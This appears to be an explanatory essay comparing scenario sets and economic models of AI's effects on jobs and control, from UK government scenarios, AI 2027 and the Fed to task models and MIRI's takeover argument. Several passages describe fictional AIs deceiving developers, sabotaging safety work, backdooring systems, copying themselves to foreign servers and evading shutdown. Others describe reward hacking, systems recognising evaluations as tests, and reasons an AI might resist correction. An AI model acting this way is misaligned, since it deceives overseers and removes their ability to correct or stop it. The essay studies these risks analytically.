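| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 4 | One system may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 1 | Capable but erratic open-source models cause accidents and misuse |

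The job-loss scenario was the safest of the five. The Knife's Edge was worrying because nobody could be sure about its most capable system, but it still scored 4 for safety. Unpredictable Advanced AI had the lowest safety score, but AI use was low in that scenario, so AI had presumably displaced few workers. No scenario in the 2026 set combines low safety with little job displacement.

The Government Office for Science lost the combination of misaligned AI and plentiful jobs when it edited its scenarios. It merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the Knife's Edge scenario because the two overlapped, cut the merged scenario's safety score from 4 to 1, and renamed it Take-Off. It then filled the gap with Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. These changes do not mean that new evidence had ruled out misaligned AI in an economy with plenty of jobs.

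The 2025 edition left out largely benign scenarios because its purpose was to give policymakers problems to solve. The addition of Augmented Growth a year later therefore doesn't mean that a benign transition has become more likely.

The Open Frontier scenario may also be an exception to the rule. AI progress slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then coordinate vast numbers of copies, gather resources, evade shutdown and become more capable over time. Job displacement is only moderate. Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, most of whom find other work at lower pay. The security score is 2, so the rule holds only if AI that evades shutdown does not count as severe.

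High capability raises both risks, because a system able to deceive its makers for years could probably also do most office work. But companies need time to adopt a new technology. The Government Office for Science compares adoption in its Augmented Growth scenario to the spread of smartphones in the 2010s, with around half of businesses using AI by 2030. Its Take-Off scenario requires adoption at an unprecedented pace. If AI spread only as fast as smartphones did, a dangerous system could exist in a few data centres while most people still had their jobs. The office acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption, but none of its five scenarios explores this.

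### AI 2027 and a contest over control

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, comes close to that missing case. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. While the British office wanted a range of possibilities, these five described the course of events they thought most plausible, mostly month by month. They have since revised their dates more than once.

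The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its best AI to do AI research. In late 2026, a cheap model replaces some workers and creates work for others. Junior programmers struggle, while people who can manage teams of AI systems do very well. Ten thousand people protest in Washington. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a system better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and other companies almost stop hiring programmers.

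In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, by September 2027. Training has rewarded success at tasks more reliably than honesty, so Agent-4's goals differ from the ones its developers wrote down. Researchers find evidence that it is sabotaging their safety work and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

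The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on with superficial repairs. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve Agent-4's own goals, and this new system wins the trust of politicians and generals. It makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it has been lying and shuts it down. The company then builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives, but it stays under the control of a very small group of people.

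People lose their jobs in both endings but receive financial support. In the slowdown, a basic income helps to end poverty. In the race, tax revenue soars and politicians, on the AI's advice, are generous to people without work, so hardly anyone objects. The ending that is worse for human control therefore includes a well-managed labour transition, at least until the AI starts killing people. In this story, successful unemployment policy is not evidence that people are still in control, and it could even make them less suspicious.

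*AI 2027* is more useful for its mechanism than as a forecast, because a long chain of specific events is less likely than any one of them, however convincing the detail. In that mechanism, AI research speeds up inside a company faster than the wider economy can adopt the results. In the Millennium Project's scenarios, a decade of labour-market trouble comes before AI sets its own goals. The mechanism in *AI 2027* would shorten that sequence to about a year.

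*Take-Off* has much in common with *AI 2027*, including an AI with accidental goals, a leaked memo, the fusion of company and state, and a race with China. The British team may not have borrowed from *AI 2027*, but both scenarios draw on the same body of ideas about AI risk, so their agreement should count as little more evidence than either would alone.

### A small escape before the job losses

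The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) builds its five scenarios from two variables: whether automated AI research speeds up progress or progress stays gradual, and whether a single actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. Neither unemployment nor control of AI is a starting variable, so both have to develop within the scenarios.

In Diplomacy, an AI escapes a little over a year before automation shows up in national economic figures. Nova, an agent developed by a company called FrontierAI, secretly puts backdoors into the company's systems while helping to improve their security. The backdoors go unused until late 2027, when a user keeps telling the public version of Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of the backdoors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before FrontierAI,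 cloud companies and the American military shut it down.

On Stix and colleagues' scale, this is probably a "deviation", the mildest grade, but it has large political effects. Governments pool money for safety research, and by 2029 the United States and China agree to stop the public release of more capable models. Automation becomes visible in economic statistics only in 2029.

In the better ending, AI researchers learn to detect deception and find a reliable way to prevent it. A treaty then licenses advanced AI and taxes the licensed companies at 25%, with the money going to the treaty's members. World economic growth reaches 7% a year. Unemployment rises where labour protection is weak, and governments turn from retraining workers to redistributing wealth.

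So a minor loss of control comes first and helps to prevent a major one, and job losses follow after the world has had some practice at governing AI. This depends on luck, because Nova is greedy and careless enough to get caught, whereas the system in Take-Off hides for as long as it needs to. In the other ending of Diplomacy, however, the ban on releases keeps outside researchers away from the most advanced models, and safety work falls behind.

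The CFG scenario Big AI combines job losses with continued human control of AI. The agents are good but not fully reliable, so they need human oversight. In the ending called "Silicon blackmail", five American companies dominate the market, and AI gradually replaces programmers, paralegals and media workers. American growth rises by one percentage point, and unemployment goes up. When the European Union refuses to loosen its rules, American firms suspend services that European businesses have come to depend on. Europeans lose much of their power over their own affairs to companies that still direct the AI. This outcome is closer to Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia than to an AI takeover.

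### The Federal Reserve's scenarios contain no rogue AI

On 16 November 2026, Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, described three scenarios from its staff (Stan 2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*). In the first, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment. In the second, growth is also above average, but AI displaces workers, and the labour market adjusts too slowly to prevent higher unemployment. In the third, AI disappoints after years of heavy investment, expected returns and share prices fall, and the economy slows. The economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains.

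Unemployment rises in two of the Fed's three scenarios, in one because AI displaces workers and in the other because AI disappoints. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, quotes Warsh as saying that the disappointment could bring "a more notable rise in unemployment", presumably compared with the rise from displacement. If so, unemployment is worst in the scenario where AI fails. The British office's Slow Burn scenario also has a fall in the AI market, in 2028, but it causes no recession in Britain.

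None of the three scenarios involves AI that escapes human control. Warsh also warned that AI empowers "bad actors", who might attack critical infrastructure, according to Pringle (2026) in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, but that is deliberate misuse by people. Stan reports that Warsh said "humans must be the deciders". He stated this as a principle, and none of the scenarios covers what would happen if humans stopped deciding.

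Warsh called AI "super intelligence" throughout the speech because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that name. The term therefore doesn't indicate whether the Fed expects AI to exceed human ability, and it would mislead someone searching the speech for discussion of superintelligence.

The omission makes sense given that Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. According to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page, the task force behind the conference is to explore what AI means for those "employment and inflation mandates". A speech from the Philadelphia Fed (2026), one of the system's regional banks, likewise offers three AI scenarios, all about productivity growth and what it implies for interest rates.

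Outside pressure has pushed in the same direction. The Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) asks for a workers' representative, on the grounds that AI's effect on jobs bears on maximum employment. A central bank can respond to job losses by cutting interest rates, but it has no comparable tool for an AI system that copies itself to foreign servers.

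The task force is probably aware of the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of human extinction, although its published scenarios do not include it. One of its three leaders, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, asked in a 2023 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth.

The remits of the other organisations also help to explain their scenarios. The Government Office for Science serves the whole British government, and officials from the Treasury, the education ministry, the Ministry of Defence and others attended its workshops. Its outside advisers included labour economists as well as researchers on catastrophic risk. Scenarios meant to serve all of them will probably include both mass job displacement and loss of control. Profits leaving Britain are also a recurring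 theme in its scenarios, as Europe's dependence on American technology is in CFG's. The AI Futures Project was interested in how AI research might speed up and who would control the result, and job loss is only one episode in its story.

The number of scenario sets that include a risk is therefore a poor measure of its probability. The Fed would probably have left out loss of control even if it were likely, so the omission is very weak evidence that it will not happen. The AI Futures Project's focus on control is equally weak evidence that it will.

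Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, for its own planning. According to the Government Office for Science, the department assumed that AI would be highly capable and reinterpreted four of the remaining uncertainties. Security became the question of whether rules can manage risk without making the country less competitive. Labour displacement was not among the four, although the department did examine effects on the health workforce. It kept Take-Off as a scenario but did not list either of the dangers that define it as a separate uncertainty.

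## Economic models of how AI could end most paid work

The British scenarios assume that half of all displaced workers find new jobs. Economists instead try to calculate such effects from assumptions about technology, saving and hiring. Several of their models imply that pay could collapse if machines could do all human work, but few predict mass unemployment, partly because many assume that people will work for whatever wage the market offers.

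### The task model

Most of these models treat production as a set of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying bricks. People can do all of them, but machines can do only some. As machines learn more tasks, displaced workers move into the rest, which pushes wages down. But machines also raise total output, and the remaining human work becomes more valuable because production still depends on it. The net effect on wages depends on how many tasks are left and how many machines there are.

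Suppose a product requires one unit of each of ten tasks, and every worker or machine can do one unit a day. There are 100 workers. In a competitive market, the wage is roughly what one extra worker adds to output:

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Products per day | Wage (in products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 300 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 300 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 500 | 50 | 0.50 |
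| 10 | 500 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 510 | 0.10 |

When the number of tasks machines can do rises from five to seven, workers benefit because they can concentrate on the other three, which limit production. When machines can do eight, there are more than enough workers for the remaining two. Some workers go back to doing the same work as machines, and the wage falls by 70% even though output rises. Adding 200 machines makes workers scarce again, and the wage reaches a new high. Once machines can do all ten tasks, adding more no longer helps workers. Output grows enormously, but an extra worker still adds only a tenth of a product. All 100 people have a job in every row.

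### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, develop this idea into a full growth model in which people also decide how much to save. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. An "automation index" marks the most complex task machines can do, and it grows exponentially, like computing power.

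Wages then depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation makes labour less scarce, while new machines, buildings and computers make the remaining human tasks more valuable. The four scenarios differ in how many complex tasks there are:

| Scenario | Years to full automation | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in line |
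| Baseline AGI | 20 | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | 5 | Wages collapse after about three years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Never | Wages collapse early, then grow again from about year 9 |

In the last scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of work, perhaps most office work, but many harder tasks are left for people. Wages fall, then recover once there is enough capital to make workers scarce in those tasks. A decade of very low pay would still be a disaster for anyone who lived through it.

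Korinek and Suh assumed the number of years to full automation, based on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. They also define AGI as AI that can do every task people can do, which is closer to the "Replacement AI" of Hendrycks and colleagues than to a system that merely passes cognitive tests.

If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually pass it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. If there is no limit, wages rise indefinitely as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks more slowly than capital can grow in the long run. If that share shrinks faster, wages collapse even though some human tasks always remain.

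The model gives the long-run growth rate of capital as (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is what a unit of capital produces per year in a fully automated economy, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With the paper's values, this is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year. Under business as usual, only 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, so wages look very safe. Wages would grow fastest if 9% were automated each year, so workers would gain from faster automation up to that rate.

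The safety margin depends heavily on A, the amount a unit of capital produces in a year. If A were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall from 18% to 3%. The model is useful for showing which quantities matter, but its numbers are only illustrations.

Wages collapse after full automation but stay above zero, because an hour of labour still earns the same as the machine capacity that could replace it. The paper's starting values imply that the wage falls by almost two-thirds and then stagnates while the economy booms.

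The condition for ever-rising wages also assumes that people can produce more of everything except labour. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. By year 25, labour is no longer scarce. In another extension, AI automates research, and technology improves so quickly that wages grow rapidly again after the collapse. The paper doesn't combine the two extensions, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

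### Why pay can collapse without unemployment

Suppose a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping as well as a person for $4. The hourly wage for bookkeeping cannot stay far above $4 for long, because employers would use the machine instead. The wage might stay higher for a while if machines are scarce or clients distrust them. But a bookkeeper who accepts $4 an hour costs no more than the machine, so there is no reason for that person to be out of work.

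If AI pushes wages down, unemployment follows only if people cannot or will not work for the lower wage. Suppose 100 bookkeepers used to earn $20 an hour. Forty find other jobs at $15. Of the other 60, 20 would accept $4, and 40 would rather live on benefits, savings or a partner's income. Without a minimum wage, 60 are working. With a minimum wage of $10, only 40 are, because nobody can legally hire the 20 who would take $4. If the 40 who refuse $4 stop looking for work, the group's official unemployment rate is zero without the minimum wage and 33% with it, even though the AI is the same in both cases.

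Many models leave out such obstacles. In the basic version of Korinek and Suh's model, one representative household supplies all the labour at the going wage and "makes no interesting economic decisions". Nobody can be unemployed in this model, so all the harm takes the form of lower wages. In a real country, a two-thirds fall would cut a $20 wage to about $7, which is below the legal minimum in many rich countries. Some of the predicted fall in wages would therefore become unemployment instead, and some people would stop looking for work.

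*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces some of the obstacles. The paper comes from an institute at Anthropic, and Jones helps lead the Federal Reserve's task force. It divides American workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. In its model, AI automates only the tasks of the cognitive group, which makes up 62% of workers.

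Two frictions create unemployment. Cognitive pay closes only half of the gap to its new market level each year, so employers lay people off in the meantime. The people they lay off then need time to change occupation, since a software engineer cannot become an electrician overnight. These are the results for the start of 2030:

| Result | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
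| Output, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario assumes that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and that no new human tasks appear. About seven in eight people in the labour force still have a job, though the labour market is worse than it was after the 2008 financial crisis. People move into physical and personal jobs, where pay rises by a third.

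This is only limited comfort, because the paper stops at 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the jobs that absorb displaced workers. Owners of capital also receive practically all of the extra output, and total labour income in the extreme scenario is only 0.5% higher than without AI. However, the model keeps everyone without a job in the labour force, so the official unemployment rate might be lower than 11.9% if some older workers retired.

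Whether average wages fall depends a lot on how easily the economy can add capital. When a machine takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the employer saves only a little. If savings are small and capital is scarce, the cost of renting machines rises and uses up the gains that would have gone to workers. In the substantial scenario, wages would be about 5.5% higher than without AI if capital were available without limit at its usual return, but about 2% higher with the paper's more restricted supply.

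Pay can therefore rise while the labour share shrinks. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages. They estimate that the share's decline accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This is good evidence that a falling labour share doesn't prove workers are getting poorer. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the wage-maximising share was estimated while production still required people and may not hold once it no longer does.

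Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, get much larger job losses from a different mechanism. In their model, AI learns from workers and makes them more productive, but it displaces them if worker and employer fail to agree on new terms. With American data, the model implies that productivity triples and employment falls by 23%, with half of the job loss within five years. In another possible long-run outcome, AI's abilities grow without limit and employment rises. Plausible parameter values also produce cycles, or several paths from the same starting point. Because the model is so unstable, the 23% is one possible outcome rather than a forecast.

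### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, generalises the $4 example. He assumes that AGI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A worker's pay then cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to replicate that worker. Pay stays above zero because computing always has other valuable uses, but it stops growing. Output keeps rising with computing power, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

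Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work. Bottlenecks probably include energy production, logistics and science, while supplementary work includes hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Some supplementary work stays entirely human but isn't especially well paid. It stays human because so many people compete for it that their labour is cheaper than the computing that could replace it.

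His most surprising result is that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages, so a competitive economy must offer them at least as much to stay in the economy with AGI. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's model, in which workers lose almost two-thirds of their pay.

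The results differ because Restrepo's proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources, while Korinek and Suh's workers also use ordinary capital. Automation creates better uses for that capital, which makes it much more expensive to rent. Workers in an AGI-free zone would have to pay the higher price, and with Korinek and Suh's numbers this would leave them exactly as badly off as everyone else. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when the zone has to compete for other scarce resources, though he thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Since real workers need buildings, tools and land, his guarantee looks fragile.

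The effect on workers also depends on what limits progress toward AGI. If the limit is computing power, AI takes over work gradually and people have time to move to other jobs. If the limit is finding the right algorithm, a breakthrough can eliminate a skill's scarcity value at once. Someone whose last protected task is automated takes a sudden pay cut, while people with tasks that AI still can't do may briefly earn very high wages.

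### What could keep human work valuable

Economists who doubt that AI will end paid work often appeal to comparative advantage, which explains why people could still trade with AI but not how much they would earn. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because time spent typing is time away from legal work. Similarly, if an hour of computing could produce $40 worth of scientific research, using it for bookkeeping would cost $40 in lost research, so a human bookkeeper could charge nearly $40 for the same work. If computing became so plentiful that an hour of it was worth only $4 in its next-best use, the bookkeeper could charge only about $4.

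Korinek (2024) notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that horses have lost most of their economic value even though they still have a comparative advantage over engines in something. Restrepo adds that full specialisation breaks down when one trading partner keeps growing. If only people did some essential task, that task would hold back the entire economy, so AI would eventually do it too. Comparative advantage therefore protects pay only while computing power is scarce.

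Computing power is still scarce by one measure. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so there would be enough to run between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 15 to 22 years to match 4 billion workers. Korinek cites an estimate that algorithms also improve by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which would cut the time to roughly seven to nine years.

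Even the shorter estimate is doubtful, because it uses the brain to gauge how much computing a job requires, and the brain is a poor guide. Korinek and Suh note that a sum that takes a computer one operation may take the brain the equivalent of billions. Bookkeeping could therefore become cheap to automate long before there is enough computing power to imitate every bookkeeper's brain. A shortage of chips can delay a fall in pay, but probably not in every occupation.

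The creation of new tasks has the best historical record of protecting paid work from automation. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then replaced about half of the lost tasks over the next 30 years. Korinek and Suh argue, however, that a new job only recombines old elementary tasks. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, involves deciding what one wants, drafting a request, and reading and judging the reply. An AI that could already do all of these could do the new job without a human. New tasks therefore protect workers from narrow automation, but not from AI that is as general as a person.

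Physical work may take longer to automate, since some things that are easy for people, such as walking over rough ground, are surprisingly hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this gap to Restrepo's theory. In this model, labour's share of income stays close to the weight of physical tasks in the economy for a long time, then falls to zero once there is enough computing power. In the paper's example, that has happened by year 100, but the date assumes that computing power grows by only about 22% a year, which is slow by recent standards. If some physical work could never be automated, labour would keep a positive share indefinitely.

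Physical jobs also protect fewer people than the number of such jobs suggests. If AI displaced most office workers, many of them would compete for jobs in construction and care. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay in such jobs still rises because the economy grows fast enough to need far more workers in them. Pay might not rise if growth were weaker or robots were better.

Some paid work may survive because people want human contact. They may want a human therapist or priest, and few football fans would be as impressed by a team of robots. Korinek expects some of this demand to last longer than protections such as distrust of machines or laws that require a human doctor. He also thinks people may be needed to judge whether AI behaves as they want, since that depends on human preferences. But he expects even these niches to shrink as AI improves. A parent who prefers a human doctor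 might still choose an AI that is much more likely to save their child.

Restrepo goes further and assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. That seems reasonable for medicine, where people mostly want to get well, but much less convincing where being human is part of what the customer is buying, as in sport. No amount of computing turns a robot into a human footballer, so Restrepo's ceiling on pay would not apply, and pay for such work could rise with the audience's incomes. Whether this could support most workers depends on how much of their money rich people would spend on other people's company and performances, which none of these models estimates.

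Societies could also reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs", such as judges and priests, could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to rise as fast as possible would start to restrict automation in year 14. The restrictions reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the country gives up almost all the output it could have had. Letting machines do the work and sharing the proceeds would sacrifice less output, but the machines' owners would have to agree to share or be made to.

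### Would jobless consumers cause a slump?

These arguments all concern the demand for workers. Another worry is that laid-off workers will stop spending, so companies will lose the customers they need. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might automate too much even if they foresaw this.

Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and AI could do the job for $30, saving the firm $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on this industry's products. The layoff therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. But if the industry has ten equal firms, the one that lays off the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. In a large competitive industry with these proportions, firms automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. An agreement to automate less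 wouldn't last, since each firm gains by breaking it. The paper's remedy is a tax on automation equal to the sales that each layoff costs other firms.

This is a real reason to expect excessive automation, but the basic model shows a milder slump than the paper's title suggests. Firms produce the same amount however many people they lay off, and lower spending reduces prices and profits without causing further layoffs. The model fixes wages and assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall, automation saves less money and excess automation shrinks. Allowing owners to spend on the industry's products shrinks it further.

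The usual reply is that the $70 has not disappeared. It goes to the firm's owners as profit, or to its customers through lower prices, and they can spend or invest it. Korinek expects demand to shift from human consumption towards investment in AI, including chips and energy. The Government Office for Science considered both outcomes, with owners making up for the lost spending in Take-Off but not in Transformation Economy.

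The reply fails if owners try to save more than companies want to invest, perhaps because investors have lost faith in AI or expect too few customers. A central bank can then cut interest rates, but it may not be able to cut them far enough. Money can also leave the country, as in Transformation Economy. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model, so their 11.9% unemployment estimate could be too low if spending fell sharply.

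Even if owners spend the money, their spending supports sales but not necessarily jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model, people consume or invest everything the economy produces, so demand never falls short, but wages still collapse. If the owners put the $70 into a new data centre, builders and electricians earn some of it until machines can build data centres themselves.

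## Arguments that superintelligence would escape human control

In the economists' models, machines can ruin workers, but they always do what their owners want. The argument for loss of control disputes that assumption. Some of its firmest defenders work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives a strong version of the argument, which rests on five premises:

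1. AI will pass human ability, probably by a wide margin.
2. AI systems that capable will pursue goals persistently.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
4. A system with the wrong goals has reason to resist correction and shutdown.
5. A sufficiently capable system would succeed.

MIRI expects human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Its research leaders put the chance above 90% unless governments step in soon.

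A five-step argument supports a number like that only if every step is very likely to be true. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 59% chance. For the chain to reach 90%, each premise would need about 98%. Someone who gives each premise 70% ends up at 17%, which is still an alarming risk. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce very different totals. Humans could also lose control in a way this argument doesn't cover, if someone deliberately instructed an AI to escape human control.

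Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They list three conditions that would all have to hold for humans to lose control: AI systems have the ability to undermine human control, they tend to use it, and their deployment gives them the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had only two requirements, capabilities and their use, and treated the deployment setting as affecting how much capability an AI would need. The extra condition is useful because banks, hospitals and electricity companies have some control over it, even if they know nothing about how the AI works.

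In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at levels that would let them do so. They found too little evidence to tell whether today's tendencies would grow into dangerous ones. MIRI thinks sufficiently capable AI would almost automatically develop dangerous tendencies, which is probably the biggest difference between the two accounts.

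### Whether AI will pass human ability

Computers that reach human level at a task often go on to surpass it. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in one year. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding processors is easier than growing a larger brain.

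In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that intelligence is not a single scale on which AI can climb far above people. People have always extended their abilities with tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

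Even if those predictions are right, people could still be in danger. An AI that was no better than people at forecasting elections could still be far ahead in biology or hacking. A person working with a much more capable AI may also add very little, which Narayanan and Kapoor grant is already true in chess. They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The claim that AI will surpass human ability is therefore the most secure of the five, and the serious dispute is about how quickly it will happen.

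MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that once AI can do something, it vastly outperforms people at it very soon afterwards. A critic in the comments replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and one of MIRI's defenders conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. A slower transition would give developers time to use AI of roughly human level to help with safety research. The critic thought that three years with such systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. This is only one person's guess, but it suggests that much of MIRI's confidence may depend on a fast transition.

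### Whether capable systems will pursue goals

A system pursues a goal, in the sense used here, if it keeps acting to bring about a particular outcome and changes its plans when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish does this. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does.

MIRI argues that any system able to complete long, complicated tasks must behave as if it is pursuing a goal. An AI that spends months building a piece of software will run into problems nobody foresaw, and it will fail unless it keeps working around them. Employers who want to replace a worker on a month-long project with AI need this persistence, so demand for automation creates demand for goal-directed AI.

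But an agent can be persistent within a task without having a lasting goal for the world. A programming agent might work tenaciously for a week, stop when the program runs, and then work just as hard for a competitor. MIRI's argument supports persistence within a task much better than it supports lasting goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that designs that maximise a single score over a long period are the most prone to trouble. One such system, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. They expect agents like that to be useless more often than dangerous in the real world.

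The distinction is less reassuring for longer tasks, because an AI that manages a company for ten years needs an aim that lasts for ten years. Some researchers are trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, but such systems would have to compete with agents that do the work themselves.

### Whether training instils the right goals

Developers train an AI system rather than writing its goals into code. The training procedure they choose adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Because the score depends only on behaviour during training, developers cannot use it to tell apart two systems that would behave identically in training but differently elsewhere.

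An AI system can earn a high score in training and still not do what people want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the score didn't accurately measure what people wanted. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the score is right. In another experiment, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

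MIRI considers the second kind of failure more fundamental, since choosing a good goal doesn't help if nobody knows how to put it into a system. It compares training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that once led them to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food.

The analogy is suggestive but loose, because developers can test a model, notice a problem and change the training, which evolution could not do with brains. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 found mixed evidence from AI itself. It said that human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive outputs, and that a wider range of training examples usually reduces mistakes like the one with the coin. It also found little evidence that such mistakes were a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

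MIRI argues that good behaviour under observation proves little about a system that can tell when people are watching. The 2025 edition gives the example of a dog that gets scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only while its owner is home. This worry was mostly theoretical for AI when that edition came out, but a year later Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests.

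It is therefore reasonable to believe that training often misses its target. MIRI's argument requires the stronger claim that training misses by so much that the system's goals give no weight to human survival. An AI with a slightly distorted concern for people might govern them badly without seeking to use their atoms for something else. MIRI thinks an AI pursuing most possible goals would not keep people alive, but developers do not pick goals at random.

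### Why a system might resist correction without malice

Suppose an AI's only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown even though it has no instinct for survival. It also has a reason to resist if its developers try to make it fetch tea instead, because it would then fetch less coffee. Money, computing power and influence would help it fetch coffee, and would help with almost any other goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to drivers who have different destinations but all need to stop for fuel.

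According to the supplement, a superintelligence could be dangerous because it was indifferent to humans, even if it bore them no malice. Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, and builders destroy the weeds on a construction site without ill will towards them.

The argument doesn't require consciousness either. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, a definition that refers only to outputs and their effects. Proof that AI feels nothing would not change the danger. An AI with feelings might be more or less dangerous, depending on what it felt and did.

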